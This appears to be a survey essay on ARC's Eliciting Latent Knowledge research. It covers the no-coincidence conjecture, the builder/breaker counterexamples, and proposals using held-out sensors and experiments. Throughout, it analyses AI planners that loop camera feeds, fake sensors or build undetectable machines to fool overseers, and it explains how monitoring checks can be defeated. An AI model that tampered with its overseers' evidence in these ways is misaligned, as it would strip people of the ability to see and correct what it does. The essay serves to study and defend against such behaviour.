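The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on an earlier step, explaining why a network behaves as it does. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a precise conjecture about when explanations exist. The conjecture concerns circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros, and the probability that none would is about $e^{-1024}$.

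A circuit with this property presumably has some structure that explains it. The conjecture is that an efficient checker exists that accepts every circuit with the property when given a suitable short hint about its structure, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is an open question. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives a stronger version using an extra assumption.

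A proof of the conjecture would support the idea that surprising behavior has an explanation someone could check. It would not show how to find that explanation or tell whether a particular forecast is an exception to it. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false.

Progress on distinguishing mechanisms has been slower. Mike Winer writes in his personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), that nobody has turned the idea of detecting a good result produced "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Some colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. Winer also accepts that, in the worst case, obfuscation would defeat any analysis of a finished network, so ARC hopes to record structure as training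 adds it.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes its program as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This estimate isn't comparable to his earlier 20%, which was about whether a conjecture was true and had no deadline.

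### Harm without knowledge

Suppose the vault's predictor works like the Fermat test. The planner searches through millions of plans, picks one that loops the feed, and the diamond disappears. The owner could not have learned from anything in the system that the plan involved tampering. People disagree about whether this would be an alignment failure.

One can argue that it would not, because ELK is about getting a model to report what it knows, and this model has nothing to report. *A bird's eye view* describes alignment as designing AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want, and this system is not trying to do anything else. Rohin Shah's point that an AI cannot exploit knowledge it lacks suggests a similar conclusion. The system would be bad at recognizing tampering, and the remedy would be to collect examples and train it to do better.

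But more examples help only if training can find an efficient procedure that tells them apart. The planner also makes this case different from ordinary ignorance. Suppose a kind of radiation can make a camera show a false picture, and the predictor has learned nothing about it. Producing the radiation would not improve a plan's forecast, so the planner would choose such a plan only by accident. When a plan loops the camera feed, the predictor correctly forecasts a good picture, and the planner chooses the plan for that reason. Searching harder makes this more likely, whether or not anything in the system can tell that the picture is fake.

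Christiano would accept a line between what an AI knows and what it doesn't if knowledge were clearly defined. He would not blame misalignment if an AI started a nuclear war as an equally competent human might. But he warns against drawing that line while "knowledge" is still so vague, because people could then attribute any failure they don't understand to something the AI did not know. An AI might take creative and competent actions that disempower humanity without knowing it, and he wants to prevent that whatever it is called.

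His warning applies even under a stricter definition of knowledge. If knowing about the loop requires an internal quantity that an outsider can read out efficiently, then this predictor does not know about it. That is a good reason to say that ELK, as a request for what the model knows, has not failed, but the vault may still be unsafe.

Christiano finds the idea of such a predictor extremely weird. He suggests that primality may be a special case because it has so little internal structure and is closer to a raw fact. Looping a feed, by contrast, involves several steps, such as opening a port, copying an hour of video and connecting it to the monitor. A predictor that worked through those steps would probably have some internal quantity representing what the monitor was connected to. Christiano proposes trying to show that this kind of mechanical understanding rules out cases like the Fermat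 test, which nobody has yet done, and then checking that real systems have it.

### Can an AI tamper without trying to?

Another option is to look for signs of tampering in whatever proposes the plans, instead of in the predictor. Suppose the owner hardens the sensors until tampering takes ten exact steps, and a random plan gets each step right 1% of the time. Only one random plan in $10^{20}$ would then succeed, so a search through a billion random plans would almost certainly find none. If tampering plans keep appearing anyway, something must be steering the proposals towards tampering.

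Christiano turns this into a two-part argument. First, the owner makes the sensors too hard to fool by accident. Second, one has to show that a system that tampers deliberately must be able to distinguish tampering from doing the job properly, even if the predictor cannot. The owner could then try to detect that ability.

Any system that proposes sensible, coordinated actions is more likely than a random search to complete ten difficult steps, whatever it is trying to do. The sensors therefore have to be hard enough to tamper with that neither chance nor general competence is sufficient without a specific aim to tamper.

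Christiano considers the second part the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer might also find successful plans without doing so. For example, the proposer might learn a collection of tricks that lead to good forecasts, with nothing inside it that marks some of them as tampering.

Still, he notes that the prime number example does not easily extend to proposers. The usual ways of constructing Carmichael numbers suggest why. If $6k + 1$, $12k + 1$ and $18k + 1$ are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For $k = 1$, this gives $7 \times 13 \times 19 = 1{,}729$. Someone who uses this recipe starts with the factors and therefore knows that the result is not prime, unlike someone who happens on 561 in a search. But there may be other recipes that don't reveal the factors.

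A plan can also avoid the ten steps by building another agent and leaving the tampering to it. Such plans may be simple enough to find by chance, no matter how hard the sensors are to fool. Christiano replies that the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so if the argument works at all, an efficient way to detect the tampering would still exist. He would first settle the case without outside agents, then deal with them separately.

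The explanations that ARC now seeks would not label any plan as an attempt to tamper, and Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the word "trying" would never appear in such a system's output. Researchers would instead ask for a probability, such as the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when an AI starts trying to take over, because the explanation would include whatever makes a takeover more likely. It would not rise if the takeover was hidden too well for an investigation to find anything. In that case, Christiano says, researchers would have to return to the question of what causes the observations.

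## Whether the ELK report's counterexamples assume knowledge the predictor need not have

The counterexamples in the original ELK report are meant to show that one way of training a reporter is worse than another. A predictor that works like the Fermat test cannot show this, because it would defeat any reporter. In each counterexample, Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that knows about the tampering and a reporter that still gives the wrong answer. But a predictor can be accurate without representing every fact about the vault, so a critic could say that in some of these cases the predictor had no knowledge to report.

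### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation in which it fails:

1. The breaker specifies how the predictor reasons, and how the people who label the training data reason.
2. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that situation.
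3. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
4. The builder can demand more detail, and can argue that the situation is contradictory or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new situation; otherwise, the builder has to come up with a new proposal. They hope to end with either a method that nobody can break on paper or a situation that defeats every method and makes them doubt that ELK is possible.

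The breaker's situation does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to be a tidy Bayes net, but they would not accept a method that failed if it were one. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little time to find another. They do exclude some counterexamples, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization (pressure during training towards simpler models) to prevent it.

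For a wrong answer to count as a failure, the breaker has to argue three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the words.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. Someone who replaces its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case.
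- The model knows the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

A model could meet the condition about understanding without having any belief about the diamond. If a question states that the diamond is in a robber's pocket, people will say it is not in the room. A model can predict that answer from how people talk, without connecting the word "diamond" to anything it uses to predict footage. So the dispute is mostly about the last condition.

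### Seven signs of knowledge

Suppose a model gives answer $A$ to a question about a fact $Z$, when a different answer $A'$ is right. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that would together be strong evidence that the model knew $A'$ was right, though they do not define knowledge.

| Feature | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about $Z$, a fact in the outside world | Failures that come from a vague question |
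| $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers | Small errors, and differences within the margin of uncertainty |
| $Z$ has observable effects that people roughly understand | Facts that never affect any observation |
| The model understands how people use the words, and answers correctly where people can judge $Z$ | Ignorance of the language |
| $Z$ matters to the loss, so that the relative loss of different outputs would change if $Z$ changed | Facts that prediction never requires |
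| Some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks $Z$, and this lowers the loss | Facts the model never picked up, or holds but does not use |
| On this particular input, and because of the same feature, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have had if $A$ had been the better answer | Facts the model tracks on other inputs but not on this one |

The last feature matters most for a predictor that stops tracking the diamond. In *Is ELK enough?*, Adam Shimi imagined a predictor that reuses its diamond variable for the fake diamond once the tampering starts. On ordinary nights the real diamond affects the picture, matters to the loss and has a variable that tracks it. Only the test on the particular input clearly rules this predictor out, though one could also argue that a variable that stops tracking the diamond at midnight does not track it "robustly".

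To apply that test, suppose the thief loops the feed and takes the diamond. The predictor gave a probability of 0.99 to the screen showing a diamond, and it does show one, so the loss is 0.01. If the diamond were still on its pedestal and nothing else were different, the recording would still be playing and the loss would still be 0.01. The theft did not improve the forecast, so the test provides no evidence that the predictor knew about it.

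The result changes if the question is whether the camera is showing the room. If the feed had been live and the thief had still taken the diamond, the screen would have shown an empty pedestal and the loss would have been 4.6. The forecast did much better because the feed was a recording, as the test requires. But if the thief had also stayed at home, the live camera would have shown the diamond and the loss would have been 0.01 again. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", so the breaker and the builder could disagree about which one to use.

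The ELK report also says that none of these features is necessary for knowledge. A predictor that simulated the whole room all night would fail the test for the diamond, because its loss would not depend on the theft, but it would be strange to deny that it knew. The report accepts that a model with all seven features might intuitively not know. It ultimately relies on human judgement, and says this does little harm for now because existing proposals fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knew.

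The list does not require the tracking feature to be readable with little computation. It therefore doesn't clearly exclude the predictor that the Alignment Research Center compared to the Fermat test. That predictor's output depends on a difference that nobody can extract.

### From the forecast to the tampering

The intuition that the predictor must know about the tampering rests on an argument with four steps:

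1. The predictor accurately forecasts the footage that a tampering plan leads to.
2. After the tampering, the footage no longer depends on the room in the usual way.
3. A predictor that assumed the usual dependence would forecast the wrong footage.
4. The predictor must therefore know about the tampering.

The breaker can assume that the forecast is accurate, and tampering by definition breaks the camera feed's dependence on the room. But a naive predictor would not always be wrong. If the thief loops the feed but never enters the room, a predictor that has missed the loop will correctly forecast footage of a quiet room. It would be wrong only if something happened that a live camera would have shown.

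Even then, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Let $\ell$ be the probability, given the plan, that the feed is a recording at six in the morning. Let $r$ be the probability that such a recording shows a diamond, and let $d$ be the probability that the diamond is on its pedestal if the feed is live. If a live camera always shows what is there, the right probability of a diamond on screen is

$$p = \ell r + (1 - \ell)d$$

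Consider three plans:

| Plan | $\ell$ | $r$ | $d$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief | 0 | does not matter | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The thief loops the feed | 1 | 0.99 | does not matter | 0.99 |
| The thief walks in on camera | 0 | does not matter | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The formula doesn't include the probability that the diamond survives behind a looped feed, so a predictor can leave it out. But a predictor that calculates $p$ this way must have a value for $\ell$, the probability of a loop, and a direct translator could report that value.

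But the guards and the loop lead to the same final number, and a predictor could reach that number by another route. It might compute a single quantity that means roughly "something will keep a theft off the screen". Commands that summon guards and commands that loop the feed would both raise this quantity. The predictor would distinguish both plans from the one in which the thief walks in on camera, and would forecast all three correctly, without having to distinguish the honest plan from the tampering plan. Its most informative honest answer to a question about tampering would be how often plans that raise this quantity involve tampering.

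Christiano and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming that the predictor is a Bayes net that computes a joint probability distribution over all its variables. If this predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with it, the tampering must be reflected somewhere in that distribution, which accuracy alone would not guarantee.

### When accurate forecasts do require the difference

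Treating the guards and the loop alike would probably lead to bad forecasts on some inputs. If so, a predictor has to distinguish them at some point in its computation.

Most tampering fails to produce normal footage. Christiano and colleagues point out that if someone replaces people with moving pictures, the camera could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone did additional work. Suppose the training records contain 1,000 plans that replace the camera feed, and only 10 of them produce normal footage. A predictor that does not detect the replacement and gives normal footage a probability of 0.99 has an average log loss of about 4.6 on these plans. A predictor that detects the replacement, but cannot tell which attempts will succeed, can give normal footage a probability of 0.01 and have an average log loss of about 0.06. Training on many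 failed attempts would therefore strongly favor a predictor that detects when a plan replaces the feed.

The strength of the incentive depends on where the records come from. If they contain only plans an earlier planner chose, failed tampering will be rare, because the planner chose plans whose forecasts looked good. Christiano and colleagues expect that developers may have to train the predictor in stages, on increasingly sophisticated plans. Unless developers also include plans the planner would have rejected, the records may contain many successful attempts at tampering and few failures to compare them with.

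Imperfect fakes give the predictor another incentive to distinguish the real diamond from an image of one. As Wentworth notes in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*, a small flaw seen in the diamond in an early frame helps to predict later frames only if they show the same diamond. An accurate predictor therefore has to treat a flawless diamond on a screen as a different object from the flawed one.

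A plain recording can also be easier to predict than a live feed, even if a person would see no difference. Suppose the camera has 1,000 pixels, each of which flickers at random between two equally likely shades. No predictor can forecast the flicker of a live frame, so each frame adds 1,000 bits to the loss. But if the thief replays footage that the predictor has already received, the flicker repeats, and a predictor that recognizes the recording can forecast every pixel. This lowers the loss by 1,000 bits per frame. The best forecast is the same for a looped night and a quiet night only if the thief adds fresh flicker, or if the developers score the forecast on what a person would notice.

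The case that the predictor knows about tampering is weakest when the fake is perfect, no later action could expose it, and the training records contain few failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered up to $50,000 for a strategy that required a new counterexample, describes a similar case. It lists features that a proposal must handle unless its author can show that they are impossible or inconsistent. One is that there may be no action after the tampering that would reveal it, perhaps because someone has disconnected the camera and the actuators and replaced the outside world with a simulation. Another is that undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with detectable tampering that a person could recognize. The predictor might still detect a similarity, but the builder cannot assume that it will.

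The same list includes, as a separate feature, that the predictor correctly anticipates the tampering. This is consistent with the other features, because a predictor can recognize the moment of disconnection even if nothing afterwards depends on it. But it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the forecast's accuracy.

### Reporters that reason like people

The report's simplest counterexample is the human simulator. It doesn't use the predictor's beliefs about the diamond, so it would give the same answers even if the predictor had none. The predictor's knowledge only determines whether a wrong answer counts as a failure of ELK. If a thief enters the room while the camera feed is looped, an accurate predictor must respond to the looping in some way, though perhaps only through the mixed quantity, but it could leave the diamond out of its representation. The counterexample is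 therefore more secure for questions about the camera than for questions about the diamond.

In the builder's next proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copied the observer would get this episode wrong, so training on the operator's labels favors the direct translator.

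The breaker responds with a reporter that draws the best conclusions it can from everything people understand. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. It fails only later, when a plan exploits something people don't understand, such as a property of transistors that lets innocent-looking conditions corrupt the camera's memory.

Christiano and colleagues argue that this reporter does as well as the direct translator in training because the predictor must have found weakness 9 too, or it could not have correctly forecast normal footage. This repeats the doubtful inference, since the predictor might have missed the weakness and forecast normal footage because footage is usually normal.

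If the predictor doesn't know about the tampering, the builder is worse off. The direct translator would report the predictor's belief that there was no tampering, and this answer would be marked wrong because it contradicts the operator's label. The bad reporter, which checked the weaknesses for itself, would answer correctly. Training would then favor the bad reporter even more strongly, so this step of the counterexample doesn't depend on the inference Christiano and colleagues make about what the predictor knows.

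The later failure does depend on what the predictor represents. To forecast correctly when the corrupted memory hides a thief whom a live camera would have shown, the predictor must respond to whatever in the plan corrupts the memory. It could ignore the corruption and still forecast correctly if no thief would have been visible anyway.

### Knowledge that people cannot catch up with

The builder then gives the operator AI assistants that run experiments and explain what they find, so that people's understanding keeps improving. The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn some things with far less computation than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take much more computation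 to train. A solution to ELK can use only a little more computation than the original model, so the assistants may never teach people everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then reasons with the best model that people can learn within that limit.

In this counterexample, it is less clear that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. A model that predicts a protein's shape does not necessarily represent the reasons for that shape. Similarly, a predictor might learn which long series of operations leave the footage normal without representing a corrupted memory. *Can ELK be brute forced* notes that a predictor might use heuristics instead of physical laws. Under the Alignment Research Center's definition, such a predictor would not know the consequences of those laws beyond what its heuristics cover.

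The counterexample can hold even if the predictor doesn't know how the tampering works, because people want to know whether the camera is showing the room. A predictor that cannot explain the corruption could still have a variable for whether the picture comes from the room. It could also lack that variable and use the mixed quantity instead. The Alignment Research Center excludes this second possibility by assumption, since it restricts its challenge to features of reality that the predictor's Bayes net accurately reflects and the human's lacks.

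The builder's most ambitious proposal of this kind is imitative generalization. It searches for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them predict best, and then has them adopt it. The breaker replies with an ontology mismatch, in which the best model divides the world into different things than people's current model does. It might have no variables for diamonds or robbers, or it might keep the names and change what they refer to. People who adopted it could predict the footage but might be unable to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in. Our diamonds would be somewhere in the code, but we would still have to find them.

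Whether the predictor holds the fact depends on how its concepts differ from ours. If it tracks every atom in the room, the atoms' positions determine where the diamond is, even if the translation is long, though it could stop tracking the atoms after midnight. The objection that the predictor may not hold the fact is strong in another case Christiano and colleagues imagine, in which an AI makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what individual people believe or prefer. Such an AI could forecast well without settling any question about a particular person. They say that one could translate its principles into predictions about individuals, but that might require new inferences as well as a translation of beliefs it already has. They admit that they cannot specify precisely what the translation should do or say why one should exist.

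### The robber who tampers first

The objection is also strong against a counterexample about timing. The builder proposes penalizing a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. The penalty should favor an honest reporter, which can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, over a human simulator, which has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will see a clue.

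Christiano and colleagues answer with an example in which the robber is more careful. He first makes sure that the camera will always show a safe diamond and that people will have no clue about the tampering. He then steals the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once the predictor has predicted the tampering, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the diamond will be safe. A bad reporter can answer that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. It answers sooner than the honest reporter, but its answer is wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

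All three possibilities occur in this story. An accurate predictor must respond to the tampering if the theft would otherwise appear on camera. It could leave out the theft itself, even if the plan determines whether the theft happens, because the footage no longer depends on it. If the robber's decision depends on something that leaves no trace in the readings or the plan, such as whether he loses his nerve, the predictor could not know what he decides.

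Christiano and colleagues themselves say that once the predictor has a predicted video, it has no reason to think further. If it stops after inferring the footage from the tampering, it has no belief about the theft for the bad reporter to withhold. The reporter's confident answer would still be worse than reporting that the predictor has no belief, but it would not contradict anything the predictor knows.

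The breaker could try to repair the counterexample by having the feed restored the next morning. The predictor would then need to know about the theft to forecast the empty pedestal. But people would see the empty pedestal too, so their belief would no longer be settled when the robber tampers with the camera.

A better repair is to let the theft leave a mark that affects the predictor's loss but means nothing to people. For example, carrying the diamond past a cable might change the flicker of a few pixels. The predictor would have to infer the theft to forecast the flicker, while people would still believe the diamond was safe. The Alignment Research Center describes the simulation that replaces the outside world as convincing to humans, which allows for such marks.

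Asking about the camera instead of the diamond would weaken the bad reporter's advantage. The predictor has to work out the tampering before it can work out that the tampering will fool people, and by then an honest reporter can report that the camera is unreliable. The bad reporter would be faster only if the predictor could infer what people will believe from a cruder argument, such as that this robber has never left a clue.

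### "7" and "Paris"

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer only questions that already mean something to people, and only when the right answer would be clear to someone who understood what was happening. They think this may be enough for safety, because an AI that reliably keeps people safe can leave harder questions for them to answer after they have had time to learn more.

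The ELK report illustrates the limit with tiny machines inside a man's brain. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". People expect no explanation beyond chance, so if the machines influenced his neurons to produce the 7, the reporter may still call it random. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer: he learned it and is reporting it honestly. If someone has hollowed out the relevant part of his brain and a machine now computes the answer, saying that he answered "because he learned the answer in school" is unambiguously wrong.

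The restriction excludes many facts that a predictor might hold but people could not understand. It does not separate the facts a predictor needs from those it doesn't. A predictor that ignores the machines when forecasting Bob's words can give "7" a probability of only about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If it tracks the machines, it may be able to forecast the 7 almost with certainty. Tracking them may not improve its forecast of "Paris", because Bob would give the same answer with his brain intact. So tracking the machines can reduce the loss for "7", where the reporter need not mention them, yet may not reduce it for "Paris", where denying them is a clear failure.

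Narrow questions can thus be about exactly the facts that a predictor need not represent. They can't help a reporter when the predictor could not have known the fact, as with the screen in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* that was in place before the first reading. The ELK report's conditions exclude that case, because a reporter that answered that the camera was probably fine would not contradict anything the predictor knew.

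### One predictor that knows

The objection to the ELK report's counterexamples is that a predictor can forecast the camera footage without knowing what happened. This is correct as a general point, because an accurate predictor need not represent which plans keep the diamond safe, and sometimes need not even represent which ones tamper with the camera.

The objection that the predictor may not know the fact is much less successful as a defense of the proposals that the counterexamples were meant to break. A proposal has to work however the predictor reasons, so it fails if one possible predictor knows the fact while the reporter denies it, even if other predictors don't know the fact.

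Christiano and colleagues construct such a predictor in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000-cell block, and infer familiar objects from how these numbers change. The predictor starts with complete histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with the observations, and forecasts from the rest. It therefore has a probability that any given cell is alive at any moment, including cells that no later observation will depend on.

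To answer whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that have the right pattern of cells there. The human simulator infers the answer from the totals, as a person would. The direct translator has to store the whole pattern for each object, while the human simulator stores only how people expect objects to behave. If the patterns are large enough, the direct translator is more complicated, so a penalty on complexity favors the human simulator even though the predictor has the answer.

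A builder might still object that training would not produce a predictor that tracks so much for no reward. Christiano and colleagues exclude the reporter that says "banana" in 2022 because they expect realistic regularization to prevent it, so the builder could ask them to exclude wasteful predictors too. But the "banana" rule is an arbitrary addition to a reporter that would work without it, whereas tracking every cell may be simpler for a predictor than also learning when to stop.

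The breaker can also avoid this argument by giving the predictor a reason to track the fact, as with the flickering pixels. The robber counterexample works only if the breaker makes that change or the predictor tracks thefts without needing to. The ontology mismatch works only if the predictor's unfamiliar variables determine where the diamond is. The human simulator and the reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses need less change, because people can ask about the camera, and the breaker can easily describe a predictor that must notice when a plan replaces the feed.

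The reply defends only the negative results. One predictor that knows the relevant fact is enough to show that a method fails, but even a method that survived every counterexample would guarantee only that the reporter does not contradict what the predictor knows. That guarantee would not help the owner of Shimi's predictor, because the predictor has stopped tracking the diamond.

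## Proposals that add sensors, experiments or prediction targets

A better reporter cannot recover the diamond's location if the predictor has stopped tracking it, but a scale under the pedestal might. Several researchers responded to the ELK report by suggesting extra sensors, experiments to run after the plan, or more things for the predictor to forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a 2022 contest that drew 197 proposals, some of which added sensors, randomized them or made them harder to tamper with.

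Christiano answers many of these ideas in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post for the Alignment Research Center. He sees two hopes behind them: that tampering with one sensor leaves traces another sensor or an experiment would pick up, and that covert tampering resembles tampering people can see. He accepts that both hopes may hold in practice. His counterexamples show only that they could fail, and he does not estimate how likely that is.

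A new sensor can help in two ways. Its readings give the owner evidence once the plan has run. If the developers also train the predictor to forecast those readings, training rewards it for working out whatever affects them. The kind of ignorance a proposal can remedy depends largely on which of these it uses.

### Held-out sensors for the people who label

In the simplest proposal, the developers install a second set of sensors, such as microphones and seismographs, but do not have the predictor forecast their readings. People see these readings before they answer the questions used to train the reporter. If a thief loops the camera feed, the seismograph may still record his footsteps, in which case people label the episode a theft even though the video looks normal. A reporter that imitates someone who saw only the video would then get this episode wrong.

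Christiano's counterexample is a better human simulator. It predicts the readings of all the sensors and what a person would conclude from them, which may take little more computation than before. It might detect the extra sensors or infer their probable locations from the developers' past behavior. Even without certainty that there is a seismograph, it can predict what one would show and what a person would conclude from that reading.

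This reporter answers correctly whenever the extra sensors would expose the theft, and incorrectly only when the tampering fools every sensor. The counterexample therefore depends on people not knowing about the theft, even though the predictor may represent it. Better labels alone cannot rule out such a reporter, and Friedl and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general.

The developers could try to keep the sensors secret by collecting all the training data before installing them. But a predictor that has learned a lot about people will know that they can build microphones. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor cannot be sure what the evaluators can do.

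Keeping a sensor secret from the predictor also has a drawback. A predictor that never has to forecast the seismograph does not need to track footsteps hidden by a looped camera feed. The reporter would then have to infer the theft from the plan on its own, but a solution to ELK allows it only a little extra computation.

Two other ideas from the contest have similar problems, according to the Alignment Research Center. One removes parts of the reporter's input at random, so that a human simulator has to guess what clues a person saw. A modified human simulator can do this by giving its best answer under uncertainty. The other trains the reporter on a series of increasingly well-informed evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. It may instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is slightly better informed than the last one in the series but still misses some tampering.

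### Sensors hidden only from the planner

Wentworth's version, in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, does without a reporter that answers in ordinary language. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the planner's score ignores some of them. Write $o_{\le n}$ for the ordinary readings before the plan starts, $o_{>n}$ for the ordinary readings afterwards, and $h$ for the held-out readings. The planner chooses

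$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; \mathbb{E}\left[u(o_{>n}) \mid do(A),\, o_{\le n}\right]$$

where $u$ scores the footage, the expectation uses the predictor's forecasts, and $do(A)$ means that the vault carries out plan $A$. The held-out readings $h$ appear nowhere in the formula. The owner compares the two forecasts for the chosen plan. If the camera should show a diamond and a held-out scale should show an empty pedestal, the predictor expects tampering.

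The planner gains nothing by fooling the scale, and it will leave the scale alone if fooling it would use up anything that could make the fake picture more reliable. But the predictor has to forecast the scale, so it can no longer merge a looped plan that loses the diamond with one that keeps it. The better human simulator is no threat either, because the owner reads the answer directly from the forecasts.

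Commenters on Wentworth's post pointed out that tampering aimed at the ordinary sensors may also fool the held-out ones by accident. If two cameras hang side by side and only one is held out, a screen across the room hides the pedestal from both. Adding ordinary cameras makes this worse, because the easiest way to fool many cameras at once may be to use a fake diamond, which fools the held-out cameras too. The check works best if the held-out sensors measure something different, so that fooling them takes separate work.

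The other weakness is that people will want to act on what the check finds. Suppose 1,000 looped plans tie for the best forecast footage, and 10 of them also happen to fool the scale. If the planner breaks the tie at random, the check catches the tampering 99% of the time. But suppose the owner rejects each plan that fails and runs the search again. If every honest plan scores lower than the looped ones, the first plan to pass will be one of the 10 that fool every sensor, even though each rejection was correct.

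Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the check can reveal that a design has failed, but that it works only once. Another commenter thought "once" was too strict, because the evidence weakens gradually. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that tampering or honest defense is the easy strategy for systems of this kind. If tampering is easy, 90% of designs fool only the camera, 5% fool everything and 5% are honest. If honest defense is easy, 5% of designs fool only the camera and 95% are honest. When the first design passes the check, the probability that it is fooling everything is about 5%. This rises to 33% for a design that passes after one failure, and 49% after two. These figures assume that the developers start afresh after each failure; adjusting a failed design until it passes would be riskier.

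Wentworth's argument also applies only to tampering by the planner. An outside thief does want to fool the owner, and may make the effort to fake every sensor.

### Forecasts for sensors that do not exist

John Maxwell proposed choosing sensors and their positions at random, and training a model to forecast a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. Christiano calls this model Predict+. Once it works, people can ask what a thousand cameras would show without installing any of them. If the model's other inputs do not reveal which sensor someone will ask about, training rewards it for tracking anything that any of those sensors could detect.

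Christiano's first objection is that training scores the model only on sensors that exist. Suppose someone asks about a camera on the north wall, and earlier footage shows that the wall is bare. The model learned in training which readings accompany a given description. If the chance that someone hid a camera there is one in a million, and the chance that someone typed the wrong description is one in a thousand, a typing error is 1,000 times more likely, so a good forecast would be whatever readings accompany typing errors. A model that assumed the camera existed, despite strong evidence against it, might give even stranger forecasts. The problem is worse for sensors that people could not have built.

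This objection applies even if the predictor knows about the theft. No training target depends on what an absent camera would have shown, so the right answer to that question does not affect the training loss. The series of evaluators has the same problem if the developers number the evaluators and then ask what number one million would answer. The Alignment Research Center expects a model to behave badly when given a number that the data-generating process could never reach.

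Even a correct forecast may not help, because a plan might involve searching for sensors and tampering with every one that is found. A camera on the north wall would have been tampered with too, so Predict+ may be right to forecast a picture of a safe diamond.

### Tiny machines and a fake egg

Adding sensors is a reasonable reply to the earlier counterexamples, where the tampering defeats sensors that somebody installed or described. But Christiano then considers tampering that no possible sensor would reveal. In the Alignment Research Center's example, an AI covertly builds many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk in time.

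Ramana Kumar, who had proposed follow-up experiments, was not convinced that tampering could go undetected by every experiment people understand. He argued in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post *ARC's first technical report* that a belief about the world should make some difference to what we expect to experience. Christiano thought it was easy to construct cases where the diamond is unambiguously gone but nothing a person could do would reveal it.

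The theft cannot be known from the sensors alone, but the predictor may be able to infer it because the plan that built the machines is still among its inputs. The tiny machines differ in this way from a screen that was there from the start.

In the same comments, a researcher known as Davidad asked whether the predictor does infer it. Once the tampering is complete, a model that distinguishes the fake state from the real one makes the same forecasts as a model that treats them as one state. Davidad concluded that the model then has no latent knowledge of the difference. Christiano replied that the model knows about the tampering because it had to reason about how the tampering works to predict the step into the fake state. Davidad answered that a model might wrongly believe that the same actions lead to the real state. Christiano doubted that a planner using such a model could tamper successfully,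 because tampering depends on different details than an honest plan does.

Christiano's reply is persuasive about the tiny machines. They have to get thousands of details right, and a planner whose predictor ignored those details would mostly find plans that fail, so the predictor has good reason to represent the tampering. The reply is less persuasive about the diamond. Once the machines control every reading, whether the diamond was stolen no longer affects the predictor's loss, so the predictor can stop tracking it.

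### Experiments run afterwards

The owner could also wait until the plan has run, then ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose a mistake. For example, the AI might show the owner how to build an X-ray machine, which then shows that the room is empty.

Experiments can also give different results for histories that the predictor could treat as the same when making the original forecast. If the training episodes include X-rays of the pedestal taken the next morning, tracking the theft would help the predictor forecast those X-rays.

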